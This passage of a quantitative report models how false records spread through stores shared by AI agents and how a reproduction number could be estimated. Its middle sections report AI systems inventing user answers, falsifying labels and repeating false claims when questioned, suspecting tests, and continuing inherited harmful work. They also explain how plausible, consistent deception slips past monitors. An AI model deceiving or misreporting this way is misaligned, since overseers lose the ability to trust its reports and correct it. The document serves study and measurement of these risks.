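For the same reason, the error share rises very slowly. Starting from one correct annotation, about 6 per cent of entries would be wrong when the database had 1,000 entries, 10 per cent when it had a million, and 14 per cent when it had a billion. A database could stay far below its long-run error share for as long as anyone uses it. Curators who saw a low and nearly constant error rate might conclude that their checks worked, although nothing in this model removes errors.

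#### Measured errors

Schnoes and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, checked database entries against 37 enzyme families with well-studied functions. In Swiss-Prot, a manually curated database, most families had almost no wrong annotations. Databases that relied mainly on automatic annotation had many more. *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases* reports that about 40 per cent of the sequences submitted in 2005 had a wrong annotation, compared with none in 1993.

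Such a rise fits the prediction that databases deteriorate, but errors accumulating slowly at a rate of 1 per cent can't explain it. In the simplified model where experiments supply 3 per cent of annotations, a database that grew a thousandfold from one correct entry would have errors in 40 per cent of its newest entries only if about 8 per cent of annotations acquired a new error. Poor matches between proteins must therefore have contributed a great deal, unless annotators copied wrong entries more often than correct ones.

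Schnoes and colleagues also warn that their enzyme families are probably harder to annotate than most proteins, so 40 per cent is not an estimate for all proteins. According to *More Than 1,001 Problems*, in most cases the annotators had recognised the overall function but confused related families. Many of the errors were therefore matters of detail, and whether they did any damage depends on what the reader wanted to know.

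Error rates also depend strongly on what counts as an error. *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* cites an earlier study by Artamonova and colleagues that found between 33 and 43 per cent of annotations in UniProt/Swiss-Prot to be wrong, whereas Schnoes and colleagues found almost no errors there in most of the families they studied. Artamonova and colleagues examined five types of annotation, while Schnoes and colleagues examined only molecular function in selected enzymes, so the results don't contradict each other. Neither result shows how many of the errors were copies.

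#### A spelling mistake that spread

Seeds are easier to distinguish from copies when the error is so odd that few people would make it independently. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* reports "Putaitve", a misspelling of "Putative", in 99 protein entries. Of these, 62 belong to eight groups of similar proteins, which suggests that software copied the misspelling along with the rest of the description.

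If each of the eight groups had its own seed and the 37 other entries were all independent mistakes, there would be 45 seeds and 54 copies, a copied share of 55 per cent. If a single typist made the original mistake, the share would be 99 per cent. Even for such an unusual error, the final count is consistent with a wide range of copied shares, because nobody recorded where each description came from.

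Curators have since corrected many of the early entries, but not the later ones. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) reports that the misspelling was still in 83 records in GenBank, a public archive of genetic sequences, and 46 in RefSeq, a more selective database that draws on it. The misspelling is harmless, but a wrong description of a protein's function can spread in the same way. The mistaken identification of some proteins as the enzyme IMP dehydrogenase spread from one database to several others.

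#### Why corrections don't reach the copies

The rules of each database determine how long a false record lasts. In GenBank, only the person who submitted a record can correct it, so an error may remain if that person has moved on or never hears of it. The organisations that run RefSeq own its records and can change them. Some copies update automatically when their source in the same group of databases changes. But when an annotator has copied a description from another record, the database often doesn't store which record it came from, so nobody can pass a correction on to the copy.

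Goudey and colleagues tried to measure the consequences in 123 million bacterial records in GenBank. They found structured information about the annotation's source for 89 million of them (73 per cent). About 9 million of these were based on source records that had since been removed or merged with others. Not all of the 9 million are wrong, since curators also remove duplicate records. But the count leaves out sources that curators corrected without removing.

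The researchers also compared each of 10.6 million bacterial proteins that had an enzyme label with the most similar protein for which an experiment had confirmed the same label. For 2.01 million of them (19 per cent), less than 35 per cent of the sequence was identical. These labels are doubtful but have not been proven false. Curators could use a list of them to decide which to test first, including those that many later records have copied.

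### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

Doctors rarely base a treatment on a single clinical trial. Researchers collect the trials on a question in a *systematic review*, and often combine their results statistically in a *meta-analysis*. Committees then use the reviews to write clinical guidelines. By the time a journal retracts a trial, for example because the data were fabricated, several reviews and guidelines may already include the trial's results.

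In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (*BMJ*, 2025), Xu, Fan and colleagues started from a database of retractions and searched for reviews that had included the retracted trials in their calculations. They then repeated the meta-analyses without those trials and looked for guidelines that had used the affected reviews.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
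| Retracted trials | 1,330 |
| Systematic reviews that included their results in a meta-analysis | 847 |
| Meta-analyses that the researchers could repeat | 3,902 |
| Guideline documents that used evidence from 68 reviews with distorted conclusions | 157 |

Removing the retracted trials changed the direction of the combined effect in 8.4 per cent of the meta-analyses, so that a treatment that had seemed to help now seemed to harm, or the reverse. It changed statistical significance in 16.0 per cent, and both direction and significance in 3.9 per cent. In 15.7 per cent, it changed the size of the effect by more than half. Meta-analyses of few trials were the most sensitive, as one would expect if a single trial makes up much of the evidence.

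These percentages also reflect the loss of patients, because removing any trial, good or bad, makes the combined result less certain. Suppose five trials of equal size together produce a result 2.1 standard errors from zero, just significant at the usual level. Removing one trial with an average result lowers this to about 1.9, which is not significant. To isolate the effect of unreliable data, the researchers would need to compare these changes with the changes from removing sound trials of similar size. A change of direction is harder to explain by lost patients alone, though it can also happen when the combined effect is close to zero.

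Journals retract papers for several reasons, so some of the retracted trials may have reached the right answer. The counts are therefore an upper limit on how many reviews and guidelines relied on false results from these trials. They leave out unretracted false trials, which may be more numerous.

Dividing 847 reviews by 1,330 trials would not give R, because some reviews included more than one retracted trial and some trials appeared in none of the reviews. More importantly, guidelines don't produce new trial results, so this pipeline has a reproduction number of zero unless later reviews take data from earlier ones. A guideline may still affect the treatment of many thousands of patients, but the researchers counted documents rather than treatments.

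Unlike a citation, a meta-analysis also dilutes false results. An author who copies a wrong page number gets the whole error, but a false trial among 30 sound ones may hardly change the conclusion. For a meta-analysis, the adoption probability q therefore depends on what else the consumer reads. A branching model that counted every review with a retracted trial as contaminated would greatly exaggerate the damage, because the conclusions of most meta-analyses still held after the retracted trials were removed.

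### Reuse, retention and correction in the four cases

| | Reuse | Retention | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misprinted citations | 71 to 77 per cent of the misprints for one paper were apparently copies | Indefinite, since journals rarely reprint a reference list | An author who checks the original doesn't pass the misprint on |
| Invented references | Some appear in several papers, but nobody has separated copies from repeated inventions | 85.3 per cent survived from preprint to journal | Moderators and editors catch a minority, and repetition can make an invented work look real |
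| Wrong protein labels | Most annotations are inferences from other records | Often years, even after curators correct the source | Corrections reach some linked copies but not most borrowed descriptions |
| Retracted trials | 847 reviews included them in meta-analyses | Reviews and guidelines can outlast the retraction | The journal issues a public notice, but others must revise each review and guideline |

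Reuse is best documented for misprints, because copies can be identified by their identical misprint. But misprints are also unusually easy to copy, since an author who copies a reference has no reason to check the digits, so the share of misprints that are copied can't be used as an estimate for false claims that a reader might find implausible. The protein databases are probably the closest to a store that AI agents maintain for one another, because software both reads and writes most of their annotations.

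Errors are retained for a long time in all four cases because journals and archives keep what they have published, and a correction is a separate record that readers may not find. In the invented system, T was 20 days for both seeds and copies, but in these examples the copies often last longer than the original error.

The four cases differ most in how easily someone could recall the copies. A systematic review lists the trials it includes, so a program could compare the list with a database of retractions and alert the review's authors within days. GenBank records the source of about three quarters of the bacterial annotations that Goudey and colleagues examined, though the version is often missing. An author who copies a reference from another paper doesn't say so, so anyone recalling the copies would have to search the whole literature for the same misprint or invented title.

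## Can rare deception contaminate more decisions than frequent honest mistakes?

Suppose an AI system makes an honest mistake in one output in 100 and deceives its users in one in 10,000, so honest mistakes are 100 times as frequent. But a system that deceives can pick a claim that readers will believe and checkers will miss, so each deception may contaminate many more decisions than a mistake does.

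When a share p of outputs is false, each output contaminates an average of p × m/(1 − R) decisions. Suppose deceptive claims spread like the false records in the invented system. Honest mistakes have the same reuse rate and write-back fraction, but they stay available for 5 days instead of 20 and convince a fifth of their readers instead of two fifths.

| | Honest mistakes | Deception |
|---|---|---|
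| Share of outputs | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Direct decisions per false record (m) | 0.5 | 4 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Contaminated decisions per seed | 0.56 | 20 |
| Contaminated decisions per output | 0.0056 | 0.002 |
| Contaminated decisions a day, with 1,000,000 outputs | 5,560 | 2,000 |

One deception contaminates 36 times as many decisions as one mistake, but mistakes are 100 times as common, so they still contaminate more decisions in total. Since m = R/w and w is the same for both, the totals are equal when R/(1 − R) is 100 times as large for deception as for mistakes. This ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111, for mistakes, so it would have to be about 11.1 for deception, which means an R of about 0.92.

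In the invented system, deceptive records would reach this value if they lasted 23 days instead of 20. The totals would still match only in the long run, because R would be so close to 1 that contamination from deception would take about 21 months to reach 90 per cent of its final level. If deceptive records lasted 50 days, R would be 2, and contamination from deception would exceed that from honest mistakes after 94 days.

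The break-even value depends on how rare deception is and on how well ordinary mistakes spread:

| Honest mistakes for each deception | R that deception needs if mistakes have R = 0.1 | If mistakes have R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

Very rare deception can therefore contaminate more decisions than honest mistakes only if deceptive claims are close to the threshold or above it.

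These totals don't measure how serious each decision is. In the first example, deception does more harm overall if the average decision it contaminates is more than 2.8 times as harmful as the average decision that relies on an honest mistake. That could happen if a system deceives mainly about things that matter, such as whether a safety test passed. Deception may also push decisions in one direction. Random errors in a hundred cost estimates partly cancel in the total, but the errors add up if they all favour the same supplier.

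### What could make deception spread further

To raise R from 0.1 to 0.92 with the same write-back fraction, λTq has to be about nine times as large. This would happen, for example, if deceptive claims had slightly more than twice as many readers a day, lasted slightly more than twice as long and convinced slightly more than twice the share of their readers.

A deceiver could raise the adoption probability q by choosing plausible claims. A misread certificate may produce a date that readers will question, such as one that has already passed or one in 2082. To make the supplier look certified, a deceptive system would pick a date that fits the supplier's other papers, or a claim that nobody can check against a document.

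Checks can also change which kind of false output contaminates more decisions. Suppose a check on new outputs catches 90 per cent of honest mistakes but only 10 per cent of deceptions. Of a day's 10,000 mistakes and 100 deceptions, 1,000 mistakes and 90 deceptions get through. Those mistakes contaminate about 560 decisions a day, and the deceptions contaminate 1,800. The check reduces contamination from both sources but makes deception the larger one.

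Where a false claim appears affects its reuse rate λ. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) describes an agent that had to interview a user and record the answers in a file that later agents treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented an answer to each question and saved them all as the user's decisions. A false claim in such a file would have many readers with little reason to doubt it. However, the user noticed at once and asked where the answers had come from, so the retention time T was very short.

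A deceptive system may also resist correction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research had the model label data in a simulated research project. The model sometimes falsified labels, and in some follow-up conversations it repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. A checker who relies on asking the author would catch many honest mistakes but miss falsehoods that the author maintains when questioned.

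### Why honest mistakes may last just as long

To go unnoticed, a lie has to agree with everything else its readers can see. If five separate sessions each invent an expiry date by picking at random from ten plausible ones, the chance that all five agree is one in 10,000. A buyer who finds two different dates will probably look for the certificate. To keep its false answers consistent, the system would need a shared memory, a common plan or a tendency to invent the same answer every time.

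Copies of the same model often make the same honest mistakes without any coordination. A reader may then find several records that agree on the same error, which a careful deceiver would have to arrange.

A false record can also persist without anyone defending it. The wrong protein labels discussed earlier lasted for years because nobody could trace the copies. A deceptive agent usually can't defend its claim for that long, since its session ends and the next agent may answer questions about the record honestly.

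Honest mistakes also vary in how hard they are to catch. If one in a hundred is as hard to catch as a deception, the invented system adds 100 such mistakes a day, and these alone contaminate as many decisions as all its deceptions. Comparing the average mistake with the average deception can therefore hide the most damaging mistakes. Deception is the larger problem only if it spreads better than even these hard-to-catch mistakes, or if they are very rare.

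### How often do AI systems deceive in actual use?

Developers' published rates differ widely, mainly because they count different things. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. This includes false reports about tools, invented facts or citations, and answers that sound more confident than the reasoning behind them. OpenAI had another model read the reasoning in "large samples" of real traffic from tests before release and flag deceptive cases. AEI, a US think tank, reports OpenAI's earlier figures for o3 and GPT-5, which also come from monitoring the models' reasoning.

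Transluce studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and looked for "overselling", where an agent gives the user a better picture of its work than the evidence supports. It counted a case as severe if the consequences were serious or the conduct was flagrant. It treated misreading a log as an honest error, but a claim with no source in the transcript as fabrication. One language model judged the transcripts, and a second argued against each severe verdict before deciding whether to uphold it.

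OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with GPT-6 Astra writing the last turn and another model simulating the tools. A monitor rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, including unauthorised actions as well as deception.

| Model and setting | What counts | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
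| o3 | Deceptive reasoning | 4.8% | Responses |
| GPT-5 | Deceptive reasoning | 2.1% | Responses |
| GPT-5.1, real traffic | Deception as OpenAI defines it | 7.7% | "Large samples" |
| GPT-5.2, real traffic | Deception as OpenAI defines it | 1.6% | "Large samples" |
| Various coding agents, public sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% | 4,788 sessions |
| Various coding agents, Transluce's own sessions | Severe overselling | 0.1% | 3,627 sessions |
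| GPT-5.6 Sol, replayed tasks | Misbehaviour at level 3 or above | 0.135% | 54,218 tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra, replayed tasks | Misbehaviour at level 3 or above | 0.063% | 54,218 tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo's simulated project | Falsified labels | 36% | 100 runs |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's simulated project | Falsified labels | 0.17% | 10,000 runs |

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 tried to get round restrictions or gain illegitimate access in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions during internal use. A model can break a rule without making a false statement, so this figure is not a rate of deception.

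Under OpenAI's broad definition, deception isn't rare compared with honest mistakes. On ChatGPT traffic with web browsing, OpenAI found at least one major factual error in 4.8 per cent of GPT-5's responses, about twice the share with deceptive reasoning. If mistakes are 2.3 times as common as deception, rather than 100 times, and have an R of 0.1, deception needs an R of only 0.2 to contaminate as many decisions. But the two counts may overlap, because an invented citation is both a factual error and a form of deception. Many of the deceptive statements also concern the model's own work, such as whether it ran a test. Few people have a reason to copy such a statement into another record, so its write-back fraction may be lower than that of an ordinary factual mistake.

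GPT-6 Astra received flags for serious cases, at level 3 or above, in 0.063 per cent of the replayed tasks. Flags at level 1 or 2, which include overstated confidence and exaggerated success, were more than 200 times as common, at 13.62 per cent. The four serious cases that OpenAI describes were all unauthorised actions, such as using a password without permission, so the rate of serious deception could be much lower than 0.063 per cent.

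None of the rates in the table can be used directly as p, the share of outputs that are deceptive. Transluce counts sessions, and a long session contains many statements. If sessions averaged 50 statements and each severe case involved one of them, 1.8 per cent of sessions would correspond to about one statement in 2,800. Transluce also counts a claim even if the agent corrects it three messages later, though such a claim may not have misled anyone. The 18-fold difference between its two groups of sessions shows how much the rate depends on the users, tasks and models.

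Monitors also make too many mistakes to measure very low rates of deception. According to AEI, 81 per cent of the responses OpenAI's monitor flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84 per cent of all deceptive responses. If the 81 per cent figure held when the monitor flagged 2.1 per cent of responses, about 0.4 per cent of all responses were false alarms. If the same monitor were applied to a model that deceived once in 10,000 responses, it would flag about forty times as many responses as were deceptive, and 98 per cent of its flags would be wrong. Researchers would have to read the flagged responses themselves to find the deceptive ones.

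OpenAI's more recent estimates for ChatGPT have a different weakness. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI removed personal details from past conversations and had the new model write a new final reply to each. It uses the results mainly to check whether a new model is much worse than the last. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the same method suggested an increase in invented facts, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details caused false alarms. Rates from replayed conversations also differed from those in real traffic, even for the same model.

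Tests that try to provoke deception give much higher rates. When OpenAI removed images, then asked GPT-5.2 about them and demanded an answer in a fixed format, the model answered anyway 88.8 per cent of the time. The rate also depends on how the task is worded. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 falsified a log in 3.4 per cent of runs when it was given a goal in mild terms, and in 21 per cent when it was told that nothing else mattered. Such tests are useful for comparing models or finding what triggers deception, but they don't measure how often the triggers occur in ordinary use.

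### What zero observed cases can rule out

The most worrying kind of deception may be too rare to appear in a test at all. GPT-6 Astra received no flag at level 4, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of showing such a case, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

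(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is approximately 3/n.

| Trials without a case | Upper 95% bound | Cases a day this would allow in 1,000,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 54,218 | 0.0055% | 55 |

The first row uses the exact equation because 3/n is too rough for so few trials. The second matches a control test by Apollo Research, in which GPT-6 Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs after the instructions explained the harm false data would cause. The last row matches the replayed coding tasks. The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to the bound. A system whose rate was exactly at the bound would still pass one such test in twenty.

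The calculation also assumes that every case is detected. If a monitor catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. A monitor could realistically miss that many cases of a new kind of misbehaviour. When OpenAI removed the description of a known kind of misbehaviour from its monitor's instructions, the monitor still flagged 95 per cent of the serious cases at level 2 or above, but it flagged fewer than half at level 3, and human reviewers mainly looked at levels 3 and 4.

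A bound from a test applies to actual use only if the model behaves the same way in both. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from several models. In Apollo's tests the share was 41 to 51 per cent, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo therefore considers the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about the model's alignment.

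Even a perfect test of this kind limits only p and gives no information about R. With 55 deceptive outputs a day and R = 0.8, deception would contaminate 1,100 decisions a day, a fifth as many as the honest mistakes did in the first example. With R = 0.98, it would contaminate about 13,500, more than twice as many as the mistakes did.

### Agents that continue what they would not start

Models that rarely start harmful behaviour may still often continue it. Wu and colleagues tested this in 20 simulated work scenarios in a study for Tencent, published in September 2026. In the main tests, four models caused harm in 0 to 5 per cent of scenarios when they began with a normal task, but continued a harmful course in 40 to 95 per cent when they took over work from another agent that had already set it.

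The models were also 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to continue such work than to obey a direct request for the same harmful action. Safety tests that use only direct requests may therefore underestimate how readily an agent continues harmful work it finds in its records.

If deceptive claims behaved the same way, a system could have a very small p and still have a high adoption probability q. But the researchers planted the inherited work, which a model with weakened safeguards had produced, and they observed no natural chain from one agent to the next. They also ran each scenario only once per model and condition. A model with no harmful outcome in 20 normal tasks could still cause harm in up to 13.9 per cent of such tasks.

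The study measured harmful actions rather than false claims, and it didn't test agents that inherited an honest mistake. An agent that trusts earlier work may continue either kind of error just as readily. The results support the idea that rare seeds can spread, but they don't show that deceptive seeds have a higher R than honest ones.

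## How could the reproduction number of a deployed system be estimated?

A developer can estimate R by tracing copies, counting the seeds in finished chains, or measuring how fast the number of false records grows. Each method needs different data and goes wrong in different ways.

### Copies per parent

Suppose an auditor picks 200 false records at random, waits until all of them have disappeared from the system, and finds that consumers wrote 160 new false records from them. The estimate of R is 160/200 = 0.8 copies per parent. The parents must include records that nobody copied. If the auditor left out the 90 or so without copies, the estimate would be 160/110, or about 1.45, which is wrongly above the threshold of 1.

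Engineers use the same ratio to study blackouts, in which the failure of one transmission line can overload others. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, analysed 8,864 line failures recorded by a North American utility over ten years. They grouped the failures by time alone, ignoring their causes. A gap of more than an hour started a new cascade, and a gap of more than a minute started a new generation within a cascade. The first generations contained 6,254 failures and the later ones 2,610, so the ratio was 2,610/8,864 = 0.29.

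This average of 0.29 combines ratios that increased greatly along the cascade. Each failure in the first generation led to an average of 0.18 failures in the next. The ratio then rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68, and levelled off at about 0.75. Once a cascade has lasted long enough to reach 0.75, one more failure leads to a total of 4 on average, including itself, compared with 1.4 at 0.29.

False claims could show the same pattern even if R never changed for any one claim. Suppose 90 per cent of seeds carry claims with R = 0.1 and the rest carry claims with R = 0.8. The overall ratio would be 0.17 in the first generation, then 0.43, 0.71 and 0.79 in the next three, because the claims that spread poorly soon drop out. An auditor who traced only direct copies of seeds would get 0.17 and miss the few claims responsible for most of the copying.

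The ratio is too low if chains stop because they have run out of places to spread. Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki (2010), in *Testing branching process estimators of cascading failure with data from a simulation*, correct for this by using only the generations before a cascade reaches its maximum size.

### Seeds in finished chains

An auditor who can't tell which record was the source of which copy can still estimate R if all the chains have ended. R then equals the share of false records that are copies:

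R = 1 − seeds/total records.

If 40 seeds led to finished chains with 200 records in total, including the seeds, the estimate of R is 1 − 40/200 = 0.8. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith prove that complete tracing would give the same best estimate. In their monkeypox data, 147 of 209 patients caught the virus from animals, so the estimate is 1 − 147/209 = 0.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.42.

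*Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* compares three versions of this approach for outbreaks between 2014 and 2016. The estimate was 0.79 from the share of imported cases, 0.83 from the sizes of the outbreaks, and 0.76 from the number of generations. The choice of formula therefore mattered little, but all three estimates rely on the same case reports, so their agreement doesn't rule out errors in those reports.

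This method can't produce an estimate above 1, so it can't detect a supercritical system. With R = 2 and the same chance of removal every day, half of all chains die out, and these contain only two records on average. The formula then gives 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, so a developer who looked only at finished chains would conclude that contamination was well below the threshold.

### Growth rate and generation time

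If contamination is growing, its speed gives another estimate. The *generation time* is the time between the writing of a false record and the writing of a copy from it. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, connect it to the growth rate r. If every generation takes the same time G, then

R = e^(rG).

If records instead have the same chance of removal every day, the mean generation time G equals T, so the earlier formula r = (R − 1)/T gives R = 1 + rG. Suppose the number of false records grows by 2 per cent a day and the mean generation time is 50 days. R is then 2.7 if all generation times are equal and 2 if the chance of removal is constant. Wallinga and Lipsitch show that assuming equal generation times gives the highest R compatible with a given growth rate and mean generation time.

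New seeds can make this estimate far too high. The invented system has R = 0.8, but its store starts empty, and after 30 days the number of false records is still rising by 2.9 per cent a day. An analyst who attributed the whole rise to copying would calculate R = 1 + 0.029 × 20, or about 1.6. At steady state, the growth rate would be zero and the same calculation would give R = 1. The analyst therefore has to follow only the descendants of a fixed group of seeds.

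The generation time is also hard to measure correctly. Champredon and Dushoff (2015), in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, warn that intervals from contact tracing differ from the ones the formula needs. When contamination is growing, most false records are young, so new copies tend to come from young sources. In the example with R = 2, an auditor who checked the age of each copy's source would find an average age of 25 days instead of 50 and estimate R at 1.5.

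### How many records are enough?

If copying follows a Poisson distribution, the standard error of R (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) is

√(R/n),

where n is the number of parent records whose copies the auditor has all traced. The formula that Dobson and colleagues give for cascades reduces to the same expression. To tell 0.9 from 1.0 at two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.05, which requires n = 0.9/0.05² = 360 parents.

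Uneven reuse raises this number, because the estimate then depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include a few much-copied records. The variance R in the formula becomes R + R²/k, where k is the dispersion parameter. These are the numbers of parents needed to tell each value from 1:

| True R | Poisson | k = 1 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 144 | 720 |
| 0.9 | 360 | 684 | 3,600 |
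| 0.95 | 1,520 | 2,964 | 15,960 |

Even with these sample sizes, the estimate would fall at least two standard errors below 1 only about half the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of showing that an R of 0.9 is below 1, the auditor would need about 970 parents in the Poisson case instead of 360.

Estimates of R from real data can vary more than the Poisson formula predicts. Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, repeatedly estimated R from samples of 25 cascades, about a year's worth for the network they studied. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.14, whereas the formula gives about 0.08 for that many failures. Uneven propagation could explain the difference, though the 0.14 comes from only nine samples.

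Assuming that copying is more even than it is can also make R seem to have changed when it hasn't. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith simulated pairs of data sets with identical R. With 100 simulated chains, they wrongly detected a change in R in 5 per cent of comparisons when they estimated k from the data, but in 11 to 16 per cent when they assumed more even spread.

### Errors in finding and linking records

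A larger sample doesn't help if the auditor systematically misses certain records or links them wrongly. With a true R of 0.8 and the same chance of removal every day, these problems would lead to the following estimates:

| Problem | Estimated R |
|---|---|
| The auditor finds half of the false records, and takes a copy for a seed if its source is missing | 0.40 |
| Half of all copies are paraphrases, and the auditor searches for the exact wording | 0.40 |
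| The auditor takes a quarter of the seeds for copies | 0.85 |
| Each record has a 5 per cent chance of attracting attention, and the auditor then traces its whole chain | 0.95 |
| The auditor counts only the copies that appear in a record's first 20 days | 0.51 |
| The auditor deletes false records on discovery, which halves the retention time | 0.40 |

Missed copies also distort estimates based on how a count changes over time. Wilting and Priesemann (2016), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, simulated a network with R = 0.9 and estimated R from how closely activity at one step predicted activity at the next. Their estimate was 0.31 when they observed 10 per cent of the network and 0.05 when they observed 1 per cent. Longer observation doesn't remove this bias.

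They solve this by comparing counts that are one, two, three and more steps apart. Observing only part of the network weakens the relationship between counts by the same factor at every distance, but each additional step still multiplies it by R. In the example, 0.312 at one step would become 0.281 at two and 0.253 at three, each 0.9 times the one before. An auditor could therefore estimate R without knowing what share of the false records the sample contains. However, the seed rate must be steady. *Characterizing spreading dynamics of subsampled systems with non-stationary external input* (2020) reports wrong estimates when outside input varies, as it would if a new model version changed the number of false outputs.

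Paraphrasing can make one chain of copies look like several separate chains. Geneticists face a similar problem when a virus mutates, and Tran-Kiem and Bedford (2024), in *Estimating the reproduction number and transmission heterogeneity from the size distribution*, estimate R from groups of patients with identical virus sequences. An auditor could calculate R from groups of records with identical wording, then divide it by the share of copies that keep the wording to get R for the claim. If a claim has an R of 1.5 and half of its copies are paraphrases, each exact wording has an R of 0.75 and eventually dies out, although the claim can keep spreading.

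*Independent repeats* look like copies, as with the misprinted citations. In the monkeypox data, 19 of the 125 clusters contained more than one patient who had caught the virus from an animal. Assuming that each cluster began with only one such patient raises the estimated reproduction number from 0.30 to 1 − 125/209 = 0.40.

Unrecorded seeds have the same effect. *A sticky situation* reports 249,250 imported malaria cases and 4,993 locally acquired cases in countries that had eliminated the disease. The local share is about 2 per cent, but health services may record only a sixth of imported cases. In that case, if they recorded every local case, the true share would be about 0.3 per cent.

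Large chains are more likely to be noticed than small ones, because each record is another chance for someone to spot the error. If the auditor then traces every chain found completely, the sample contains too many large chains. Thorough tracing can therefore make the estimate worse unless the auditor also looks for isolated false records. In Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith's simulations, estimates were fairly reliable when investigators found at least 80 per cent of cases.

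Chains that are still growing will produce copies that the count misses. *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* adjusts its calculation for clusters that might have grown after the count ended. An auditor could instead follow every record for three mean retention times after its creation. If the chance of removal is constant, about 95 per cent of the record's copies would have appeared by then. Using only records that have already disappeared would bias the sample towards short-lived ones.

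When someone notices a chain and starts correcting it, the correction lowers R itself. An estimate made during an audit is therefore right for the system under audit but too low once the audit ends. To estimate R without the audit, the auditor can divide the number of copies by the total time the records were available, then multiply by the usual retention time. If 100 records were available for 10 days each and left 40 copies, consumers copied each record an average of 0.04 times a day. With the usual retention time of 20 days, R would be 0.8, compared with 0.4 during the audit.

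### What a system would have to log

Most of these problems arise because the auditor has to reconstruct the chains afterwards. AI agents could record much of the necessary information as they work:

| What to log | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| An identifier for each record, and the source of each claim in it | Seeds, copies and R |
| The time of each reading, and who or what read the record | Reuse rate λ |
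| Whether the reader relied on the claim | Adoption probability q |
| Whether the reader stored the result where others can find it | Write-back fraction w |
| When each record appeared and when someone corrected or removed it | Retention time T |

The log has to cover claims as well as files, because someone may correct one sentence in a report and leave another false. It also has to remain after the records it describes are deleted. When Wu and colleagues tested agents that inherit harmful work, they used an append-only log, where programs can add entries but can't change old ones, and attributed each action to the agent that took it.

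Adoption is the hardest to log, since an agent may retrieve a false record and ignore it, or make the same mistake without it. The developer can measure the record's effect by running the same tasks with and without it. If 43 per cent of outputs contain the false claim when the record is present and 3 per cent when it is absent, the record raises the rate by 40 percentage points.

### Tests with harmless marked errors

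Finding natural errors by random search would be slow. If one stored record in 2,000 were false, an auditor would have to check about 720,000 records to find 360 false ones. The developer could instead plant errors with known locations and wording in a closed copy of the system. For example, they might add invented suppliers, each with a false certification date and a unique reference number. If one of those numbers appeared in a later report, the developer would know that the report drew on the planted record, even if an agent had rephrased the rest.

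Wu and colleagues used markers to test whether information could pass between supposedly separate containers (isolated environments for running programs). All three freshly generated markers arrived, and disconnecting the receiving container from the network blocked the transfer. The test didn't involve a language model, so it measured possible exposure but not whether a model would adopt the information.

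To measure all the factors, a developer could plant 200 errors and let agents do their ordinary work. Suppose the agents read the errors 2,000 times, relied on them 800 times and stored 160 of the results. Each error was read 10 times on average, q was 800/2,000 = 0.4, and w was 160/800 = 0.2, so R was 10 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the errors lasted 20 days on average, λ was 10/20 = 0.5 readings a day.

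The developer should also count copies directly, because multiplying separate averages can be misleading. Suppose agents read half of the errors 18 times each and adopt them 10 per cent of the time, and read the other half twice each and adopt them 70 per cent of the time. The averages are 10 readings per error and a 40 per cent chance of adoption. Multiplying them gives 4 contaminated decisions per error, but the actual average is (1.8 + 1.4)/2 = 1.6.

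The planted errors should resemble natural ones in plausibility and location, unlike a meaningless codeword. The closed copy also needs realistic tasks and correction procedures. If it has no human readers, the developer can't use it to measure how often people would rely on an error or fix it, and would have to take those rates from logs of the live system.

### What current studies leave unmeasured

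Wu and colleagues measured only part of adoption, and say that contact rates, recovery rates and R itself "require instrumented cluster experiments", meaning tests that log what happens across a whole group of agents. The group experiments with planted codewords and claims don't provide these values either. None of these studies measured the reuse rate, write-back fraction or retention time of false records in a working store, or the adoption probability for errors that nobody planted.

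## Which change reduces contamination most?

A company can reduce contaminated decisions by using a more accurate model, deleting records sooner, checking claims before storing them, or having its agents consult fewer records. The best choice depends on how close R is to 1, what each change costs and how much useful work it prevents.

### The effect of a 1 per cent change

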